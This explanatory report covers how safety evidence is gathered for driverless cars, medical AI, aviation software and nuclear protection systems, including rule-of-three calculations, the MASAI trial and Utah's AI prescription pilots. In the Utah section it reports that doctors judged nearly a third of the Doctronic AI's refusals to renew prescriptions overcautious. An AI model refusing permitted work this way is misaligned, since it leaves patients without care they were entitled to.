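Each kind of evidence has gaps, so engineers combine several kinds in a safety case. The main claim might be that a release poses no unreasonable risk on Phoenix's surface streets in normal weather. Narrower claims support it, and each needs its own evidence. For example, engineers might use simulation to show that the car yields to pedestrians, hardware tests to show that it can stop safely if a sensor fails, and emergency drills to show that remote staff can answer the car's requests in time. A reviewer can then look for a claim with weak support or a danger that no claim covers.

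Salako and Muhammad describe how the main standards divide this work. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 covers danger from a system that works as designed but cannot handle a situation, such as a camera that misreads a scene in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to components that use AI. UL 4600 sets out how to structure and scrutinise the evidence for the whole vehicle. It does not prescribe a set of road tests or an acceptable crash rate, so two companies could follow it and still accept different levels of risk.

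ISO 21448 includes a formula for when to stop road testing. The formula, which appears in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), is RAND's calculation for a record with no failures, applied to hazardous behaviour instead of deaths. At 95% confidence, a limit of one hazardous act per 100,000 miles requires about 300,000 miles without one. If the system commits a single hazardous act in that distance, it fails the test. The calculation is sound only if the test routes include the dangers that matter, and the company has to argue separately that they do.

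Standards have also lagged behind machine learning. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) found that car-industry standards covered training data and changes over a system's life less than general AI standards did. ISO/PAS 8800, published shortly afterwards, addresses part of that gap. Ullrich and colleagues also note that further training changes a neural network's weights and makes earlier proofs about it obsolete. A safety case therefore needs new evidence after such an update, even if the rest of the car stays the same.

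Waymo's framework groups dangers by whether they come from the system's design, come from the car's behaviour or arise while the service is running. Liu and colleagues object that companies publish too little about their internal tests for outsiders to judge them, and that examining a system part by part cannot replace an independent test of how the whole car drives. Their criticism is fair, but an independent driving test would not cover everything in a safety case either. For example, it would not have shown how Waymo's remote staff would cope with a citywide power cut.

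Fleet miles enter this process after the release, which Waymo's *Safety Impact* page calls "retrospective validation". A low injury rate supports the overall claim, but the narrower claims need their own checks. For example, an analyst could not tell from Waymo's injury rate that its cars were still passing stopped school buses after an update. If companies published their main claims before each release, along with the observations that would disprove them, outsiders could judge how often the release process makes mistakes.

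### Who decides on a release

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing autonomous cars with a driver, testing them without one and deploying them to the public, and the state's Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. A company that applies for a deployment permit must define where and when its cars will operate, and certify that its own tests show they are safe. The department can later suspend or restrict the permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and with Waymo's freeway driving in 2026.

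The federal government has traditionally not approved driving software before release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, which cover features like brakes, lights and crash protection but not how well software drives. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption. NHTSA mostly acts after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

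Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before it can legally drive itself. The government's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Fleet miles alone could not show that a car meets this standard, because nobody has a reliable crash rate for careful drivers. In 2025 ministers planned to start pilot passenger services in 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

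In China, national ministries and city governments share the decision to release. A national programme set up in November 2023 lets carmakers and fleet operators apply together to run Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on public roads in approved cities. Cities also grant their own permissions, typically first for road tests, then for demonstrations, and then for paid service on approved roads. These stages resemble California's, but the conditions vary from city to city.

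In all of these places, regulators depend heavily on evidence the company produces about itself. British and Chinese national authorities have more power to refuse a release, while the American federal system relies more on finding faults quickly once the cars are on the road.

### Should a slightly safer car go on sale?

RAND returned to the subject in 2017 with *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They modelled what would happen if the United States allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and compared this with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the futures they modelled, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

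About 39,000 people a year die on American roads. If cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent about 390 deaths a year, so waiting ten years for a better car would lead to about 3,900 more deaths. The case for early release is stronger if experience on the road helps engineers improve the software faster.

A 10% rule cannot work as a test that cars pass before release, because nobody could know beforehand that the cars were 10% safer. At RAND's human death rate, testers would need about 55 billion miles of driving for an 80% chance of confirming such a small improvement. About 600 people would die over that distance with human drivers, and about 660 with a fleet that turned out to be 10% worse. Waymo would need nearly 300 years to drive that far at its recent pace, while a fleet that did a tenth of American driving would need about two months. The rule could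 still guide how quickly a fleet expands, provided that regulators watch the results and can stop the expansion.

A reduction in injuries could be confirmed sooner than a reduction in deaths. At RAND's injury rate, confirming a 10% reduction would take about 780 million miles, or roughly four years of Waymo's driving. That would not prove that the cars also reduce deaths, but it would make a large fleet of more dangerous cars much less likely.

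Critics also doubt that the total number of deaths should decide whether driverless cars are released. Koopman's imaginary fleet, whose victims are all children in crosswalks, would pass RAND's test if it killed 10% fewer people overall. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, cannot choose whether to encounter a driverless car. The public may also demand much more than a 10% improvement. Koopman and colleagues cite a survey in which half of respondents would accept driverless cars with a crash rate below one per 2 million people.

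Early failures can delay the technology too, as Cruise's withdrawal after the San Francisco crash showed. A premature release that led to a ban on all driverless cars could result in more deaths than a cautious one. Kalra and Groves are right that waiting leads to avoidable deaths, and a regulator that demands near-perfection should have to justify that demand. But their argument applies to cars that are in fact safer, and the safety case has to establish whether a new release is safer.

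## Validating AI in medicine

Regulators of medical AI can use the fleet-miles calculation by counting patients instead of miles and harm to patients instead of crashes, but the counts are much harder to obtain. Drivers and bystanders notice a serious crash at once, while a missed cancer may take two years to appear, and nobody may ever connect it with the software. Randomised trials give medicine a better way to compare AI with humans than driving has, but even a trial with 100,000 patients is too small to detect very rare harm.

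### From miles to patients

| Driving | Medicine | Where the match fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles | Scans, patients or prescriptions | Risk differs greatly from patient to patient |
| Crashes | Harm to patients | Harm may appear late, and the illness itself may cause it |
| Human crash rate on the same roads | Clinicians' results with similar patients | Hospitals seldom measure how often clinicians make mistakes |
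| Operational design domain | Intended use: the condition, patients and setting the system is for | Hospitals differ in ways that no map shows |
| Rider-only miles | Decisions that no clinician checks | Few systems work this way |

A large number of uses can be as uninformative in medicine as supervised miles are in driving. Doctronic, an American company with an AI health assistant, applied to Utah for permission to renew prescriptions automatically. Its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cited more than 14 million chats. Those chats gave people health information rather than prescription renewals, and the count doesn't measure what happened to them afterwards. The company also cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan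 matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's founders co-wrote that study, which also tested a different use from renewing prescriptions.

The closest medical equivalent of rider-only driving is a system that gives a result without a clinician checking it. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. It detected 87.2% of the cases that needed a specialist and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other people. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but an independent centre used better images to decide who had the disease, regardless of the software's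 result, a check that systems in everyday use rarely get.

Doctors have also borrowed the levels of driving automation. *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence* (Bitterman, Aerts and Mak, 2020) proposed similar levels for medicine. In *High-performance medicine* (2019), the cardiologist Eric Topol used the driving levels to argue that medicine should not aim for Level 4 or 5, and that doctors and software should work together. Utah has since approved the kind of autonomy that Topol thought medicine should avoid, so regulators now need evidence about it.

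### Harm that nobody records

Suppose software screens 10,000 people, 50 of whom have a disease, and flags 40 of the 50. Doctors test everyone it flagged and confirm the 40 cases. The other ten get a negative result, and another hospital may diagnose some of them a year later. The first hospital's records would include the 40 detected cases but not the ten missed ones. Researchers can estimate unreported car crashes from surveys and insurance claims, but to find missed diagnoses they have to test a sample of the people the software cleared, or follow everyone until the disease would have appeared.

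Even when someone records the harm, the cause is often unclear. Suppose 10,000 patients renew their prescriptions, and 200 of them would have gone to hospital within three months anyway. If bad renewals send ten more, the total rises to 210. Chance alone typically moves a count of 200 up or down by about 14, so no one could tell from the total that 1 patient in 1,000 had been harmed. Doctors could investigate each admission, but often could not tell whether the drug or the disease caused it.

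Clinicians also stop many of the software's mistakes, as test drivers do in supervised cars. If software recommends 100 harmful treatments in 100,000 cases and doctors catch 90 of them, ten patients come to harm instead of 100. Doctors can also make results worse if they abandon a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. The same system may therefore do well in one clinic and badly in another.

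### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, offered a model that scored each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before anyone outside the company published a large test of it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan ran that test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, comparing the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert level they studied, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis. That is about seven false alarms for every correct one, and the model still missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Doctors had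 already given timely antibiotics in most of the cases it caught. It flagged only 183 cases, 7% of all sepsis cases, that doctors had not treated promptly.

Epic had reported a much better result. Such models are commonly judged by the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. Patients and treatment habits also vary between hospitals, so a result from one hospital may not hold at another.

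By 2021 the model had a very long record of use, but that record did not reveal the problem because few hospitals had compared the alerts with later diagnoses. Epic has since revised the model, so the Michigan figures do not show how it performs now.

A later study at the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that the model was about as good as guessing on predictions made before doctors had recognised the illness. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures and start antibiotics, and the model could pick up these signs in the patient's record. A model can therefore appear to predict a disease when its predictions partly reflect what doctors already suspect.

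### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance determines which patients get the AI. The two groups then have similar illnesses on average, and harm from other causes affects both about equally. Researchers can therefore check whether harm is more common in one group without working out why each patient came to harm.

A robotaxi company could in principle randomly assign each customer to a robotaxi or a human driver, but it would need an enormous number of trips to compare injury crashes. At Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 53,000 chance of an injury crash. In breast screening, about 1 woman in 570 has an interval cancer, which is a cancer not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last. Researchers can therefore collect a useful number of them from far fewer people.

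The Swedish MASAI trial did this with 105,934 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software scored the mammograms for risk, sent them to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas. Earlier results from the trial had shown that radiologists had 44% less reading work and that 29% more cancers were detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Neither figure showed whether the software was missing dangerous cancers. The researchers had to wait for the data on interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet*.

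| | With AI | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was a non-inferiority test with a margin of 20%. The AI group's rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. This overstates the result because chance could easily explain the difference.

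The trial also passed only narrowly. With this many interval cancers, the AI group's rate had to be about 11% below the other group's for the upper end of the confidence interval to stay under 20%. If the AI had made no difference, the trial would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case the AI led to unnecessary treatment. Later screening rounds will help distinguish these cases, but a difference in deaths would take many more years to measure.

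MASAI is still much stronger evidence than a fleet comparison of similar size. Public bodies and a cancer charity funded it, the control group came from the same clinics in the same years, and the researchers followed up women in both groups whose screening had found no cancer. But it tested only one software system in one country, and at least one radiologist read every scan, so it is not evidence that software could read mammograms alone.

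Results from trials of AI advice depend even more on how clinicians respond to it. At Penda Health's primary-care clinics in Nairobi, the AI Consult tool checks a clinician's notes during a visit and gives a green, yellow or red signal. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits, and by their ratings, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

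The researchers measured errors in written records, so some of the improvement may come from better notes. The effect on patients' health, the more important outcome, was unclear. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Confirming a difference that small would take about 49,000 patients with known outcomes. The researchers compared groups of clinicians rather than individually randomised patients, so they would need even more patients. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, wrote the study with Penda, so outsiders also need to repeat it.

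The study also shows that an AI tool's track record in a clinic depends on the workplace as much as on the software. At first, clinicians in the AI group often finished visits with a red warning unresolved, much as the other clinicians would have. The share of visits that ended this way fell to about 20% only after Penda had trained and encouraged its staff to act on the warnings. A clinic that installed the same software without that effort could not expect the same results.

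Randomisation doesn't help much in detecting very rare harms, because detection is still limited by the number of patients. Trials are also slow. The MASAI breast-screening trial began enrolling women in 2021 and reported interval cancers in 2026, by which time hospitals could buy newer software. As with cars, the old result applies to the newer software only if there is good evidence that it is no worse than the version tested.

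### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah tried a staged release instead of a trial. Its agreement with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, let the company's AI renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label, and the system checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs, and it must pass difficult cases to a doctor.

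Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The signed agreement required doctors to approve renewals in advance for only the first 250 patients across all drugs. They would then review the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they were issued, and after that 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first step, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctors must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, and the office must give permission, before the AI can send renewals in that group directly to pharmacies.

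By the rule of three, 250 cases without harm show with 95% confidence only that the rate of harm is below about 1.2%. The table applies the same calculation to other stages and includes a newer Utah pilot. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that software from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels in this pilot, and that doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 afterwards.

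| Cases without harm | Highest harm rate still plausible | Chance of such a record if 1 case in 1,000 causes harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 90% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first stage) | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two stages as signed) | 0.24% | 29% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | practically none |

A service that renewed 10 million prescriptions a year would harm 1,000 people if 1 in 10,000 renewals caused harm, and 120,000 if 1.2% did. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 120 times as many cases as the state requires for a group of drugs. A limit of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling. It would be much too high for a blood thinner, because a wrong renewal could lead to a stroke or a fatal bleed.

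Reviewing each group separately helps, but the groups are broad. The agreement's list has more than 35 heart and blood-pressure drugs in one class. If the state uses those classes, the 250 cases could be mostly renewals of a few common pills, with hardly any of the riskier ones. The original list put flecainide, which can cause dangerous heart rhythms, in the same class as ordinary blood-pressure tablets. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

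The 250 cases also can't establish the AI's own rate of harm, because a doctor approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. They are the equivalent of supervised miles. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board wrote to the state to complain that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and to call for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). State officials refused on the grounds that doctors were still reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That review is a good reason to think patients were safe in the first stage, but not that they would be safe in the next.

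The first stage can measure how often doctors disagree with the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, based on a small sample and reviews by the company's own doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

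The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor, because second doctors apparently saw only the cases in which the first had not approved the renewal, so their opinions could only raise the rate of agreement. For a fair estimate, second doctors would also have to review some of the renewals that the first had approved, without knowing the earlier decision. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as with each other, which is a better comparison. The state has also started an outside evaluation.

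The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors called 31% of those decisions overcautious. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might spare patients a needless delay, but the reviewed cases would then come from a more cautious system than the one in use.

A doctor agreeing with the AI does not establish that it is safe, however, since both can overlook the same problem. The regulatory agreement's benchmarks for moving between stages measure approvals, agreement with doctors, requests for a human, speed and customer satisfaction, but not harm. The company must report an adverse health outcome only if it "becomes aware" of one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported after about three months that nobody had told the state of a serious incident.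 That is reassuring about obvious disasters, but a patient who went to hospital with a slow bleed might not think to tell the app. The office also said in this update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The later monthly samples would catch common mistakes but few rare ones. If 1 renewal in 10,000 is harmful and the AI issues 30,000, about three would be harmful. A doctor who checked a random 10% of the renewals would have a 74% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

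Utah has made its newer agreements stricter. For pilots in which AI starts a treatment, the state requires at least 95% agreement with doctors and no failures of the built-in safety limits before oversight is reduced. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and puts doctors back in charge of every decision, but these rules, too, depend on someone discovering the event.

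The pilots also lack a human benchmark. Ordinary practice has failures too, since doctors often renew routine prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and people who run out of medicine come to harm. A trial could account for both by randomly assigning patients to the AI or to ordinary care and comparing hospital admissions. If 1% of patients had a drug-related admission within three months, ruling out a 20% increase would take about 74,000 patients. That is far more than the first two stages include, but a national service could enrol that many quite quickly.

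### Approval and monitoring rules

Utah can waive its own rules on who may prescribe, but the FDA decides whether software is a medical device. The FDA has not overseen the Doctronic pilot. The chatbot "should probably be considered a device", according to a *New England Journal of Medicine* article quoted in the consumer publication *Worst Pills, Best Pills*. If so, the company also needed federal permission.

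Makers of most AI devices get that permission by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often using stored scans or records instead of a trial that follows patients. Congress has excluded from device rules some software that only advises clinicians and lets them review the reasons for its advice. That exclusion assumes a doctor has the time and knowledge to catch a mistake. The Michigan and Nairobi studies give reason to check that assumption in each workplace.

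American law covers updates to medical AI more explicitly than updates to driving software. A maker can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes the maker intends to make, the tests each must pass and how it will assess the risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain a scan reader on images from new machines and release it only if it still finds 90% of cancers in a fixed test set. If the FDA approves the plan and the new version passes, the company can release it without a new application. The plan is useful because it publicly commits the maker to a standard before the results are known. But it doesn't protect patients for whom the new version works less well if the test set leaves them out.

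After a medical device goes on sale, its maker generally has 30 days to report to the FDA any death or serious injury the device may have contributed to, or any malfunction that could cause one. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA publishes the reports but warns that they cannot be used alone to calculate how often harm occurs, because they are incomplete and nobody records how often people use each device. The American crash reports have the same gap, since they do not include mileage. With AI, clinicians may also not recognise a wrong answer as a device malfunction.

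In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies assess most diagnostic software before sale under the Medical Device Regulation. A maker normally has to return to its notified body before making a significant change. It must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health, and watch for a rise in less serious incidents. European law comes closer than American law to requiring exposure data, because makers' periodic safety reports for all but the lowest-risk devices must estimate how many people use a device and, where practicable, how often. But outsiders can rarely see those reports for ordinary diagnostic software.

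The EU's AI Act adds requirements for record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring in use. It also allows changes that the maker planned and assessors approved in advance. As of late 2026, its main duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply to medical devices.

According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care Could Shape Public Trust*, at least five American states passed laws in 2026 restricting AI in mental health care, and California required health facilities to make sure clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use AI. Requiring a human in the process may prevent harm, but regulators still need outcome data to know whether it does.

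### What a clinical exposure register would record

A hospital group or health service could collect that data in a register of AI use. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make Doctronic's pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records. The argument there was about better renewal decisions, but links to such records would also let somebody find out what happened next. A usable register would contain:

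- **Every use.** It would include cases that the software passed to a doctor and those in which the patient gave up, since a company could otherwise improve its record by leaving out the difficult ones.
- **The exact system.** Each entry would give the software version, its alert threshold and any local settings, so that analysts could compare results before and after an update.
- **The patient and setting.** Age, condition, other drugs, hospital and type of scanner would show whether the use matched the intended one, and which groups had too few cases to judge.
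- **The human's part.** The register would keep the AI's recommendation, the clinician's decision and whether the clinician had seen the recommendation first. Analysts could then separate the mistakes that doctors caught from those that reached patients.
- **Outcomes on fixed dates.** Staff would check hospital, pharmacy, cancer and death records for every patient after, say, 90 days and two years, without waiting for complaints.
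- **A check on negative results.** Specialists would re-examine a random sample of the people the software had cleared, to estimate how many cases it had missed.
- **A comparison group.** Patients who had ordinary care in the same period would provide the human benchmark, preferably with chance deciding who got which.
- **Shared causes.** If one faulty update or drug list harmed 40 patients, the register would link the 40 cases so that analysts could treat them as one fault.
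- **Missing patients.** If staff could not trace 3,000 out of 30,000 people, nobody could claim a harm rate below 1 in 10,000, because just three harmed patients among the 3,000 would already reach it.

An independent body should keep the register and publish the totals, including the number of uses, for each version and intended use. Companies would still investigate their own systems' failures, but they would no longer be the only ones able to count them.

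## How aviation, nuclear power and rail use operating history

Aviation has the exposure data that medicine lacks. Airlines log their flight hours, and government investigators examine every fatal airliner crash. But regulators do not rely on flight hours to approve a new design, because the failure rate they require is too low to measure before the aircraft enters service. Nuclear engineers can test some safety systems directly, and makers of industrial and railway equipment can count past service as evidence under strict conditions.

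### One failure in a billion hours

American and European regulators expect each type of failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once per billion flight hours. They derived this figure from the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators took that rate as the limit for the whole aircraft, assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, and divided the limit equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

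By the rule of three, confirming with 95% confidence that a system meets the target of one failure per billion flight hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to fly that long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to wait for even one failure under a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight.

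| Copies under test | Average wait for one failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by extrapolating from the rate at which they found and fixed bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with an experimental program whose chance of failure per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% over six rounds of repair. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

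Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and have the computer use the majority result. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

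Testing cannot show that such shared failures are as rare as required. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the combined system would fail about three times in 100 million hours. If two versions instead failed together once in 100,000 hours, the system would fail more than 300 times as often as the engineers believed. A year of testing would have a 92% chance of detecting no such failure.

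Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that evidence from testing, bug trends, redundancy and good engineering practice, even when combined, could fall short of some requirements by several orders of magnitude. In a simple Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting another s hours. After a million hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another million but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another billion. Engineers usually know more at the start than this calculation assumes, but they would need very strong evidence from other sources to be confident of a billion more hours.

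### What aircraft certification relies on

Regulators instead require a strict development process, redundancy and an analysis of what could go wrong. For the most critical software, developers have to trace each requirement to the code and tests, and show that the tests exercise every decision in the program. Designers duplicate computers and power supplies so that one broken part does not bring down the aircraft. Analysts work out which combinations of failures would be catastrophic and estimate how often each would occur.

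These estimates are fairly reliable for hardware, because parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, and separate units mostly break independently. Software is different, because identical copies contain the same design errors. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the aviation software standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

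In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that, in summary, regulators required a very low failure rate, admitted that nobody could prove a system met it, and accepted an inadequate method instead. They thought it would be more honest to admit the uncertainty and decide openly how much risk to accept. They also complained that nobody recorded how often software properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

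Strigini acknowledges that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe. This record is good evidence that the whole system of design, maintenance, pilot training and accident investigation works, but weaker evidence for the software development process alone, since pilots and backup systems may have prevented many software errors from causing crashes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered airline service in May 2017 with new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and a false reading could make it act repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight that crashed on 29 October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

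Deliveries give a rough estimate of the fleet's flight hours. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* counts about 250 aircraft delivered by November 2018 and 387 by March 2019. If deliveries were steady and each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet had flown about 540,000 hours before the Lion Air crash and 880,000 before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The real totals were probably somewhat lower, because deliveries usually speed up as production grows.

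By the rule of three, 540,000 hours without a fatal crash would show only that the rate was below about 5.6 per million hours. That limit is more than 5,000 times the certification target for a single kind of failure, so the clean record was almost no evidence that MCAS met the target. The long record of earlier 737s was not evidence about MCAS either, because those planes did not have it.

Judging by the numbers alone, the first crash could also have been bad luck. An airliner type with one fatal crash per 10 million hours from all causes would have a 5% chance of at least one in its first 540,000 hours. The chance of two or more in 880,000 hours would be only 0.4%. But the regulator did not need a second crash to learn of the danger, because within days of the first it knew that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which could happen on any MAX.

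The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines in November 2018 and reminded pilots how to recover. On 3 December it estimated that MCAS, if left unfixed, could cause more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The estimate assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The House report gives the fleet's life as 30 years, and Good Morning America as about 45.

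At 3,000 hours per aircraft a year, 15 crashes would mean roughly one per 29 million to 43 million hours, a rate 23 to 35 times the certification target. But the fleet was still small, so on these figures the chance of another such crash in the roughly 345,000 hours before the Ethiopian accident was only about 1%. This helps explain why the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a software fix, which the agency expected by July 2019.

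The estimate depended almost entirely on the assumption about pilots. If half of all crews had failed to respond correctly, the risk would have been 50 times higher, and the chance of a second crash in those hours about 45%. A simulator test in 2012 had already given reason to doubt the assumption. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation, although FAA guidance expected pilots to react within four. The pilot called the outcome "catastrophic", and Boeing could find no record that it had told the FAA about it.

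The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had a similar failure on another flight. The crew regained control only after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down. The captain reported a problem but did not mention that the crew had cut power to the motor or that the stall warning had been active throughout the flight. With a fuller report, engineers might have recognised the danger before the next flight.

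Three such failures, two of which ended in crashes, are too few to estimate how often crews would recover. The first two crews flew before the warning, so their experience does not directly contradict the FAA's assumption about crews who had received it. But according to FlightGlobal, the warning did not mention MCAS. The FAA said it used such estimates alongside other safety tools, and that a new estimate on 12 March supported grounding the fleet the next day. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's.

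Boeing's failure analysis was also out of date. The company assessed single and multiple failures before it changed MCAS during flight tests, and did not repeat the assessment afterwards.

### Nuclear protection systems

A nuclear protection system shuts down a reactor when pressure, temperature or another measurement passes a safe limit. It may go for months without acting, so engineers measure the chance that it will fail when needed. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year on average and the system fails one time in 1,000, it will fail to stop the reactor about once in 1,000 years.

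Engineers can use RAND's calculation for a fleet with no deaths, counting demands instead of miles. For 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the number of independent tests without a failure, n, must satisfy:

0.999ⁿ = 0.01

n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) = 4,603

The method is practical here because engineers can simulate demands much faster than they occur. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing to their aviation target would take if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control system that handles ten inputs a second would need 1.1 million years of testing, while a system that acts once a month would need 16 days. They warned that each test usually takes longer for slower systems, and that somebody has to check each answer.

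Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, was allowed at most one failure in 10 million demands, and the one proposed for the UK version of the EPR reactor at most one in a billion. By the same formula, demonstrating these limits would take about 46 million and 4.6 billion tests. At one test a second, that is about 18 months for Sizewell B and 146 years for the EPR.

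Faster computers can shorten these times by running many simulated copies at once. The main doubt is then about the test equipment. If there is a 1% chance that the program checking the results overlooks the failure engineers are looking for, running more tests will not remove that doubt.

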